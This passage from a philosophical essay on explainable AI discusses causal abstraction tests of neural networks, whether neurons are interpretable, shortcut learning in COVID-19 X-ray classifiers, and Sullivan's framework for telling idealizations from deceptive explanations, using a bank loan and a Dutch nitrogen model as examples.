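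Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network if every allowed intervention has matching effects in both. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the algorithm and the network agree. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt also developed a formal theory of approximate abstraction, which measures how far the two can differ.

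This test is much harder to pass than Sullivan's map, which compares only outputs for the same inputs. An algorithm that matches the network on every swap leaves out most of the network without misdescribing it, so it is also an abstraction in the philosophers' sense. If the match is only approximate, the algorithm is partly false of the network. It is then an idealization, and someone has to explain why the mismatches don't matter.

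### A perfect match with an untrained network

To swap v, we have to find it in the network. The network may not keep v in a separate set of units, so researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible translation of a layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which represent v. They normally allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' values, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

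Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions. The network must have enough units for the algorithm, and the possible inputs must be listable, as texts are. Different inputs must never produce the same activity in a layer, and for every possible output, some activity in each layer must lead to it. If every applicant produces different activity, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. For each swap, it lists some activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the algorithm's work takes place in the map.

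Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the same order the second time and picks the recipient accordingly. The researchers tested it on four sizes of the language model Pythia, the two smallest of which never learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm still matched all four sizes perfectly before any training, when their weights were random. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can perform the task.

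Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task, though it was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count these results as evidence that networks store information linearly, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Allowing only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but allowing every map makes a match meaningless, and nobody has a principled way to choose a limit in between.

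Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind if we can pair its states with the computer's states however we like. David Chalmers replied that the pairing must also give the right results for inputs the object never received. Causal abstraction includes such a requirement, because it tests swaps that don't occur in normal use. The untrained Pythia models show that this requirement isn't enough if the pairing is unrestricted.

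Even a good fit under intervention therefore doesn't show whether a model is an idealization or a fiction. A physicist who could redefine pressure after each measurement could make any gas law fit. Physicists prevent this by settling how to measure pressure before they test the law, and a causal abstraction needs a similar restriction on its map.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

The flexible maps did fail one test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. The map had matched the algorithm to the network only for the names used in training.

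Dan Friedman and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2023 with simplifications that seemed much less likely to mislead. They trained small networks to balance brackets and to complete computer code, then simplified the networks' internal activity by keeping only a few dimensions of it or by grouping similar states together. The simplified versions matched the original networks more closely on familiar kinds of examples than on new ones, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified version sometimes failed on new examples that the original network handled, but it sometimes did better than the original, which makes it just as misleading as a description of that network.

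For example, suppose the bank's network adds two internal quantities to get a score. Among past applicants, the first typically varies by 10 points and the second by 0.1. The second accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, so a method that keeps the main dimensions of variation will drop it. If the bank then starts lending to self-employed people, for whom both quantities vary by 10 points, the simplified model will miss half the variance.

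Ameisen and colleagues later tried to address this problem by training their features on varied text and making them reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not just the network's final output. This should make it harder for the features to get the right answer by a method the network doesn't use. But the researchers warn that even features with no error on the training data might have learned a different function from the network's and fail on unusual text.

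Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose treating each explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They did this to show what happens when researchers run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that feature attribution, sparse features and even causal methods can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The flexible maps for Pythia would fail the simplest version of the proposed test, since they did perfectly on untrained networks, while the linear maps came close only on trained ones.

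### Neurons or sparse features

Researchers build these maps and replacements because they assume a network's own units are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the units mostly aren't. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the main early evidence for superposition, but he now thinks he and his colleagues misread it.

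The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what one counts as a single thing.

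In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This is probably the closest thing in the field to the gas law, because the researchers set something real to zero, measured the error, and can restore as much as they like. They also don't have to train a second network, which might work differently from the original. But 2.9% is an average, and some texts could depend heavily on weak activations.

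They also tested the quality of short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted strong activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the first experiment to 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons they needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The number matters more because someone trying to follow an explanation has to read the neurons that remain.

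How much of a network we can leave out also depends on what we want to explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) find that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next words. That part may be enough for someone who only wants to know why the model chose a particular word.

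Researchers at Anthropic, where the replacement method comes from, have also reconsidered neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which connects two otherwise unrelated questions. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata less than it may seem to, because a neuron that rarely contributes unrelated concepts at once could still contribute them on different occasions.

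In the most direct comparison, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that sparse features did better than strongly active neurons from the same 18-layer model on every measure, including ratings of interpretability. Cammarata blames neurons' poor reputation partly on weak tools and older network designs, so repeating the comparison with current models and better descriptions might give a different result. Results on practical tasks are mixed. In Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

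*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. That figure needn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a mechanic could recognize nine tenths of an engine's parts and still have little idea how it runs.

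### Is there one right description?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think much of this search for the right units rests on a mistake. Interpretability researchers often write as if each network had one true decomposition, so they are troubled by feature splitting, in which the features they find become narrower or broader depending on how many they train. For example, Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that no single feature was active for all of them. Larger sets of features tended to contain more specific ones.

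Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. They recommend choosing a decomposition that suits the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. This advice is close to Potochnik's view of science and to multiple-models idealization.

Philosophers also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal component that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. Researchers use "feature" for both. The distinction helps with the neuron that adds "John". Everyone can agree that the neuron is the vehicle, but its content seems to be one thing if we go by its effect on the output and two if we go by what activates it. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these determines content in animals and people. They haven't settled the question,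 but they can point out that how many jobs a neuron has depends on the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are less willing to accept many descriptions. They argue that a network's learned structure contains exactly one explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. An account has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer, over a specified range of data. LIME's weighted sum has no intermediate steps, so it can't have explanatory faithfulness, however well it fits the network's outputs.

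This definition of faithfulness improves on comparing outputs, but it seems too weak. Two systems can have matching activity at every layer on familiar data and still react differently when somebody changes a unit or supplies an unusual input, as Ameisen and colleagues warn. The definition should therefore also cover interventions and specify how far beyond the data the match has to hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do separately require that explanations be causal and open to refutation. They also state that the whole enterprise depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is false, a readable account of a network may always have to leave out something that matters.

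The two views conflict less than they appear to, because there can be a single fact about what a network computes and many accurate ways to describe it at different levels of detail. But Williams and colleagues can't accept usefulness as the only test of a description, since a map that is really a lookup table is useful as long as the names stay the same. They ask that a decomposition support causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different contexts. The flexible maps for Pythia don't meet that standard, because they stopped working when the names changed.

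## When the thing explained is itself a model of the world

The ideal gas law describes gases, so a physicist who doubts it can measure a gas. An explanation of a classifier instead describes another model, which may itself be wrong about the world.

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks to find out what they relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific publications and various websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore distinguished the patients with COVID-19 from the others.

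The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did not close the gap, and neither did labeling an image positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers looked different in the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' outputs significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. So the maps correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers, but anyone who read the maps as a guide to COVID-19 would have mistaken the markers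 for signs of the disease.

### How two distortions combine

Suppose a network diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and a simple surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of patients. The surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it disagrees only where the network is right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where the network is wrong.

The second distortion can therefore hide the first. Suppose LIME can list only a few regions of an X-ray, and it lists only the lungs and omits the marker. The explanation is wrong about the network but matches what doctors know about the disease, so they will probably trust it.

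An explanation can mislead people about the world even when the data contain no misleading shortcut. Suppose a blood test's reading is the true level of some substance plus the instrument's drift, and a second sensor records the drift alone. The best way to predict the disease is to subtract the drift from the reading, so the drift gets a weight of −1 although it has nothing to do with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes popular explanation methods for systematically giving importance to such features. The weight is correct as an explanation of the model, which would do worse without the second sensor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that drift protects people from the disease.

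### Networks as toy models

Sullivan thinks that scientists can learn about the world from a network that doesn't resemble it, because they already do so with toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealized. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the closest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin would stay put if only 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. No real city works like this, but the model shows that mild preferences could be enough to segregate one.

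Neural networks aren't simple, but Sullivan argues that they work in much the same way when scientists use them to study real phenomena. She finds idealizations at every stage, from the choice of data to the explanation of the results. For example, a well-known network for detecting skin cancer takes only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its developers had to resize the dermatologists' photographs. Her example of fully connected networks is less convincing. She says that using one means assuming that its inputs are causally independent, but such a network can learn to respond to any combination of inputs, and its design includes no assumption about how they are related.

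Sullivan's list also includes a trained network's reliance on proxies, which would cover the markers on the X-rays. Nobody chose that distortion, and it fails Strevens's test because it replaces something relevant to the disease with something irrelevant. Sullivan can accept this because she proposes asking whether a network's idealizations have failed, instead of whether the network resembles its target. However, she doesn't yet have an account of what counts as failure.

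To explain how a network could represent something it doesn't resemble, Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen, who holds that a model represents its target if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. For example, a photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours is as informative as the original to anyone who knows about the inversion. A network needs two translations. An explanation method first turns the network's weights into recognizable features, and a key then turns those features into a cautious claim about the world, such as that a certain pigmentation may indicate melanoma.

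We have the key to the photograph before we start interpreting it. The key that gives true claims about the COVID-19 networks translates a marker into "this image came from the collection of positive cases", which is a fact about how researchers gathered the images. DeGrave and colleagues had to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from to find that out. Sullivan acknowledges that perhaps nobody knows the right key for a particular network.

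In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan had already argued that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a network is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity. Whether Schelling's model explains actual segregation depends on whether real people move because of the preferences it assumes, not on whether he used coins or a computer. Nobody had tested this when he published the model, so it explained only how segregation could arise. Studies in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause.

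Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, doubt that evidence is enough. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 known structures. A great deal of evidence connects its predictions to real proteins, yet the predictions don't explain why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan could reply that she asks for evidence that the dependencies a model has found also operate in the world, which accurate predictions don't provide. But to look for such evidence, scientists have to know which dependencies the model has found. Schelling's rule takes one sentence to state, whereas somebody would have to extract the dependencies AlphaFold2 has found from the network. So opacity does limit understanding, by making it harder to find a hypothesis to test.

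### If the model contains no causes

Páez doubts that most machine-learning models are meant to represent causes. In his view, they detect correlations that are useful for prediction or classification, and their surrogates only simplify those correlations. He exempts models that scientists use to find causes, so he and Sullivan are mostly talking about different models. The COVID-19 networks fall between these two kinds, since they were practical tools but were supposed to work by recognizing signs of disease.

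In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) replies to Sullivan with another comparison, to phenomenological models. These describe how something behaves without giving the mechanism, as the gas law did before physicists derived it from assumptions about molecules.

If Páez is right, a causal theory of idealization can apply to the network's output but not to the phenomenon. The marker made a difference to whether the network diagnosed COVID-19, but not to whether the patient had it.

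The problem remains even if a network uses the right signs. COVID-19 makes parts of the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, and a good network uses that cloudiness to diagnose the infection. Editing the cloudiness out of the image would change the diagnosis but not the infection, because the cloudiness is a cause of the network's output and an effect of the disease. Even an accurate list of the factors that made a difference to the output is therefore not a list of the causes of the disease.

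Buijsman (2026) goes further in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, arguing that, strictly speaking, there are no causes in a network either. When a bank runs its network, electrical signals in a chip cause other signals. But the bank could run the same network on a different chip, and an applicant who wants an explanation isn't asking about electricity. Buijsman therefore treats the network as an abstract, mathematical object, and reads an explanation as a claim about what the output would have been if the input, or something inside the network, had been different.

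Buijsman goes through the conditions that the philosopher James Woodward sets for an intervention, such as that a change to X may affect Y only through X. A change to a network's input can meet all of them once we remove the word "cause". So researchers can keep most of the tools of causal explanation, including methods from causal inference such as the swaps that test for causal abstraction.

But without causes, it is harder to say why explanations run in only one direction. We explain a refusal by the applicant's income, and not the other way round. Yet software that finds counterfactual explanations starts from the decision and calculates the closest input that would change it, so the input and the decision seem to depend on each other. Buijsman's solution is to appeal to the order in which a program has to run. The network calculates the output from the income, and changing the output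 by hand would not change the income.

Some explanations of machine-learning models don't involve any order of steps. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another carry a disease, and a test detects 90% of carriers and clears 90% of non-carriers in both groups. It then flags 26% of the first group and 42% of the second. Someone might ask why the developers didn't also make these two figures equal. They couldn't, because doing so is mathematically impossible for any test that is better than guessing. Buijsman calls this explanation by constraint and concludes that explanations of machine learning get their direction from more than one source.

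Buijsman's proposal makes it easier for a theory of idealization to explain a network, but not to explain the world. Strevens requires a derivation to mirror the causal process. For a network, we could require the derivation to follow the calculation instead, and keep the rest of Strevens's procedure for removing whatever made no difference. But diseases have causes, and we learn nothing about them by treating the network as mathematics.

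### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin argue that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a network whose predictions are perfectly reliable and still be wrong about the phenomenon. Making the network more reliable or the explanation more faithful, they add, wouldn't help. Tests of reliability compare predictions with outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the network, so neither shows how the phenomenon works.

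They go through three cases. The first is the markers on the X-rays, a shortcut that stopped working at new hospitals.

In the second case, the shortcut works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks also relied on how the patient was positioned, and that positioning was related to the diagnosis in both datasets. If one network used signs of disease and another used positioning, and the two agreed on every patient anyone could examine, no test of their accuracy could tell them apart. Adding another hospital would help only if the networks disagreed there, which would return researchers to the first case. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the networks, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create that case on purpose, which requires knowing what to change.

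In the third case, the model uses no shortcut and is right about every possible input. Galileo found that a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive seconds. One model could add up these odd numbers and another could square the number of seconds, and they would always agree, since 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². A faithful explanation of the first would describe a body that adds to its distance second by second, as real bodies do, and one of the second would describe a multiplication. A scientist who had only one of these models couldn't tell whether it worked the way the falling body does, even with perfect predictions and a perfect explanation of the model. Oh and Jin say that if her explanation happened to match the phenomenon, she would have been lucky and wouldn't have knowledge.

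The third case seems to show a little less than Oh and Jin conclude. They count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure, along with causes and mechanisms. If a model's inputs are doses of a drug, and the model is right about what every dose would do to a patient, a faithful explanation of it does show how the patient's health depends on the dose, and only the mechanism remains unknown. But doctors could hardly know that the model was right about every dose without giving patients different doses, and the results would be the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin say is missing.

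They also consider building causal assumptions into the network, so that it can work only the way the phenomenon does. This can prevent shortcuts, but the scientist then gets back an assumption she put in. The approach also leaves open how the network carries out each step.

Not everyone needs to know how a phenomenon works, and Oh and Jin agree that a reliable model can justify believing its predictions. But people who don't know why something works also don't know when it will stop working. In the 1790s the British navy began giving all its sailors lemons to prevent scurvy, and for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed for no apparent reason. Boge and Mosig recount that boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective, and that the failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C.

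### Truth within limits

Oh was more optimistic in an earlier defence of post-hoc explanations, arguing that they can lead to scientific knowledge if researchers combine them with expertise about the subject and test the resulting hypotheses. Oh says these explanations offer "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits that the researcher states openly.

For example, Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in slices of pancreas. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network instead relied on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and hormone-producing cells. It was shorter in people with diabetes, and the researchers tested this difference statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

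This is a good example of an explanation leading to a discovery. The researchers used the explanation to decide what to measure, but the evidence for the discovery is the measured distances. Those measurements don't show whether the fat cells contribute to the disease or result from it. On this reading, Oh's defence is compatible with the later paper with Jin, which accepts that explanations can provide candidate hypotheses. The later paper adds that even a candidate needs some outside support, because a faithful explanation also includes accidental patterns in the training data that help the model predict.

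Bounded factivity sounds like the range of validity of the gas law, but Oh admits that it gives no way to measure the bounds. It would also need two sets of bounds, one for where the explanation matches the network and another for where the network matches the world, and the two may overlap very little. For example, LIME might describe the COVID-19 network accurately for an X-ray from Valencia, where the network does badly.

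### What would justify the step to the world

Boge and Mosig also hold that explanations of networks can contribute to scientific understanding, provided they are part of a wider research process and lead to claims that scientists can test. A good test separates a hypothesis H from a rival H′ that accounts for the existing data equally well. The effect of new evidence E is easiest to see in Bayes' rule, written with odds:

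P(H | E) / P(H′ | E) = P(H) / P(H′) × P(E | H) / P(E | H′).

Suppose we think H′ is three times as likely as H. If E has a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.1 under H′, the last fraction is 9, and observing E makes H three times as likely as H′. In Oh and Jin's second case, the two hypotheses predict the same diagnosis for every available patient. The last fraction is then always 1, so the odds stay the same however many of these patients we add.

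Boge and Mosig look at three cases. In the first, a network's heat map seemed to show where a tissue sample was cancerous, but it might only have been picking out bright pixels. Researchers stained the sample to locate the cancer independently, and the stain matched the map. This showed what the network had recognized but nothing new about cancer. In the second, heat maps of one type of tumour highlighted regions rich in mucus. Scientists already knew why such tumours produce mucus, so nearly all of the explanation came from existing theory.

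Their third case comes closest to a discovery. Christian Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict which compounds act on both proteins in a given pair rather than on only one. For one pair, Shapley values indicated that the models relied on a caffeine structure in the molecule. The researchers then found in the literature that chemists had already identified a different group of caffeine derivatives that act on both proteins. This match would be unlikely if caffeine's importance were an accident of the training data.

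Boge and Mosig conclude that the hypothesis about caffeine survived a real test. But the data also contained a few compounds that had the caffeine structure and were recorded as acting on only one protein. The models got almost all of these wrong. Unless the records are incomplete, the structure isn't enough by itself, so the hypothesis needs to specify what else a compound must have.

Some of the outside evidence can come from better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test collections of COVID-19 X-rays for particular shortcuts. If such a network can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. Failure to tell them apart rules out only the shortcut that the network tests for. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in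 three curated by medical professionals.

For shortcuts that never fail by themselves, Oh and Jin suggest finding a ward that positions every patient the same way, so that positioning no longer reveals the diagnosis, or adding signs of disease to an image while keeping the positioning fixed. Both methods depend on medical knowledge and show only what the network relies on. To show that the signs it relies on come from the infection, doctors need evidence from patients, such as tissue samples or X-rays taken before and during the illness.

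A causal claim needs the most evidence. For caffeine, chemists could alter the caffeine structure in a compound and measure whether the compound still acts on both proteins. If they can't make the altered compound, Boge and Mosig suggest comparing a large, varied group of compounds that contain the structure with a similar group that doesn't. Either test could justify a causal claim about the compounds, even if nobody knew how Feldmann's models made their predictions.

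## Explanations for practical purposes and non-expert audiences

Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law works as an idealization mainly because physicists know where it is false. She contrasts it with the Dutch nitrogen model, which tracked pollution from roads for only 5 kilometres but pollution from farms much farther. A farmer applying for a permit couldn't be expected to know about this difference.

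In *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen*, a study for the health institute RIVM, Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) explain that the 5-kilometre limit applied only to permits for individual projects, such as a new road. For its national figures, RIVM tracked road pollution across the whole country. Sullivan briefly describes the limit as a way to save computation, but Roest and colleagues describe it as a policy choice and see no technical obstacle to calculating beyond 5 kilometres.

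They also give figures showing how unequal the treatment was. A source near the ground, such as traffic, that emits about 850 kilograms of nitrogen oxides a year deposits 53 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year at 50 metres and 0.03 at 5 kilometres. For farms and factories, the permit software kept calculating until the amount dropped to 0.005 moles. For roads, it stopped at 5 kilometres, where the source was still depositing six times that amount.

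According to the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, a court ruled in January 2021 that the limit needed a better justification. In a later letter published there, the minister told parliament that the government would use a 25-kilometre limit for every kind of source. The court accepted this in April 2023, according to another letter there.

The new limit is also a large distortion. In the RIVM figures, only 11% of the nitrogen oxides and 27% of the ammonia, which comes mostly from farms, land within 20 kilometres of their source. But the new limit treats roads and farms alike, and the government could give reasons for it. One was that nobody had checked the model's calculations for a single source against measurements beyond about 20 kilometres. Sullivan's main point therefore still holds after the corrections. The old limit wasn't unacceptable just because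 it was false, since the new one is false too.

### The parts of Sullivan's framework

Sullivan calls her framework SIDEs, short for separating idealization from deceptive "explanations". In this framework, an idealization succeeds if it meets a standard for each part and the parts fit together.

The first part is the purpose. An explanation of an automated decision might be meant to help someone understand the decision, contest it, change it, or check it for bias. The purpose has to suit the setting and be fairly specific. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to establish trust, but patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand, while other people trust a decision only once they can follow the reasoning. Explanations for these two groups can safely leave out different things.

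The idealization practice comes next. It is a way of simplifying, together with a reason why the simplification is acceptable. Minimalist idealization is acceptable because it helps people understand, so designers of an explanation with a different purpose need a different reason.

The ideals are the values that guide the practice, such as simplicity. Advice on how to get a loan must also be feasible for the person who receives it.

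The rules test whether a method meets these ideals, as map, elimination and prob do for difference-makers. A rule has to capture the ideal, and the method has to pass the rule's test in an experiment.

The last part is the explanation that users see. It has to fit the purpose, and users have to recognize that its scope is limited. A company can often choose among several explanations, so it can pick one that makes its model look fairer than it is. Sullivan counts this as a failure even if the method passed every earlier test.

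Sullivan finds that researchers often evaluate explanation methods in ways that don't fit the methods' purpose. Several research teams have designed methods for advising people on how to change a model's decision, then evaluated them by asking whether users understood how the model decides. They should have asked whether users could act on the advice.

The 5-kilometre limit fails in a similar way. Ignoring the nitrogen that lands 30 kilometres away does no harm for someone who only wants to know how a new road affects the nature reserve beside it. But if the purpose is to treat roads and farms fairly, the limit fails however accurate the model is close to the road.

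SIDEs is a set of questions without thresholds. It doesn't specify how feasible advice has to be, or how many users must recognize an explanation's limits. Sullivan leaves it to researchers to develop such tests for each use.

### Advice for one loan applicant

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future (recourse). These purposes can differ widely, even for a single loan application.

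Suppose a bank's network calculates an applicant's score as

income (in thousands of pounds) + 4 × years in current job,

takes off 15 points if the applicant was born abroad, and approves anyone with at least 36. The applicant was born abroad, earns £30,000 and has been in her job for three years. Her score is 30 + 12 − 15 = 27, so the bank refuses. If she had been born in the country, she would have scored 42 and got the loan.

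She would also have got it with an income of £39,000 and everything else the same. This counterfactual is exactly true of the network, but it could easily mislead her. Many people who want to earn £9,000 more have to change employers, and that would set her years in the job back to zero. Suppose, too, that her current employer gives everyone a raise of £1,000 a year. These are some of her options:

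| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies again at once | £30,000 | 3 | 27 | refuse |
| Gets a raise to £39,000 | £39,000 | 3 | 36 | approve |
| Moves to a job that pays £39,000 | £39,000 | 0 | 24 | refuse |
| Stays for two years | £32,000 | 5 | 37 | approve |

If she follows the counterfactual by changing jobs, her score falls. A new employer would have to pay her £51,000.

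The network adds up income and years in the job separately, so an explanation of the network can ignore any connection between them. Advice to the applicant has to take that connection into account, because it is about what will happen when she acts. Sullivan concludes that recourse needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. In this case the only two rules are that a year in the same job adds £1,000 to her income and that a new job sets her years back to zero.

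Ignoring such connections can also make advice too demanding. At 4 points a year, the applicant would need three years to gain the 9 points she is missing, but the raises shorten this to two years.

Sullivan cites a 2020 survey by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who found that most research on recourse didn't even aim for a causal model. Karimi and others later admitted that the true causal model is rarely known in practice, as Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI*. One response is to use probabilities. If the applicant has a 70% chance of a raise each year, independently of other years, she will have at least 35 points after two years and need one raise to reach 36. The probability of at least one raise in that time is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. After three years she will have enough points even without a raise. The bank could tell her both, and should add that the advice may no longer hold if it retrains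 the network in the meantime.

None of this advice mentions where the applicant was born, although that was the most important reason for the refusal. The advice can leave this out because she can't change it. Sullivan considers the omission legitimate as long as the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining its decision. Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien have suggested calling such advice a recommendation. If the bank instead wrote that it refused the loan *because* the applicant earned less than £39,000, she would have no reason to suspect that her birthplace mattered, and she might not contest the decision even though she had good grounds to do so.

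A clear label only partly solves the problem, because the applicant still doesn't know what the bank left out. Sullivan thinks one explanation could sometimes serve both purposes, but probably not when the largest difference-maker is something a person can't change. The bank would then have to give her two explanations, one of how the network reached its decision and one of what she can do next.

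### Understanding as an ability

Páez judges an explanation by what it enables people to do. He argues that a simple surrogate is a tool for understanding a black-box model. People understand the model if they can use and manipulate it successfully. For instance, they should be able to predict what it would do in other cases, and perhaps fix or even game it. He also requires the surrogate to approximate the model reasonably well, and wants developers to test the surrogate on the people who will use it.

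The loan applicant learned one fact about the network from the £39,000 counterfactual, but couldn't tell from it what would happen if she changed jobs. Someone with a simple picture of the whole scoring rule could have worked that out. Páez concludes that people need some understanding of the whole model before they can make sense of explanations of single decisions.

Another advantage of this account is that researchers can observe whether people have an ability. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose six groups of abilities: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. In their example, a company uses software to rank job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to understand one result, the hiring manager needs to know how the software generally uses information about applicants,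 and a developer who wants to improve the software needs to know how its code works. Speith and colleagues also cite psychologists who found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, which is a good reason to test people's abilities and not just ask whether they understand.

But a useful explanation can still mislead. If the loan applicant stays in her job for two years and then gets the loan, she has manipulated the network successfully, but she may still believe that the bank first turned her down because of her income. Páez could reply that she understands very little, because she would be wrong about what would have happened if she had been born in the country. That is fair, but it means we can't judge her understanding only by whether she got what she wanted. In Speith and colleagues' terms, she can intervene but can't assess whether the decision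 was fair.

One of Páez's own examples raises a different problem. He thinks patients would benefit most from the decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes model, because it shows that lower cholesterol and less tobacco can change which risk group the model puts them in. But the model used prescriptions, demographic information and the diagnosis codes in patients' records. A patient who stopped seeing a doctor might never get the code for high cholesterol, and so might stay in the low-risk group without being any healthier. That patient would have gamed the model, which Páez counts as a sign of understanding, but would have learned nothing about how to avoid diabetes.

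Páez recognizes that a surrogate doesn't supply the missing causal information. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he proposes that a surrogate should be "causal enough" for its users. Scientists would need a detailed account of the causes, while other people might manage with a few variables and some spurious correlations. This seems sensible, but Páez says only that how causal is enough depends on the context, and leaves the details to further research. For the diabetes patient, it matters whether lowering cholesterol would reduce the risk of the disease, and we can't find that out by testing how well the patient uses the tree.

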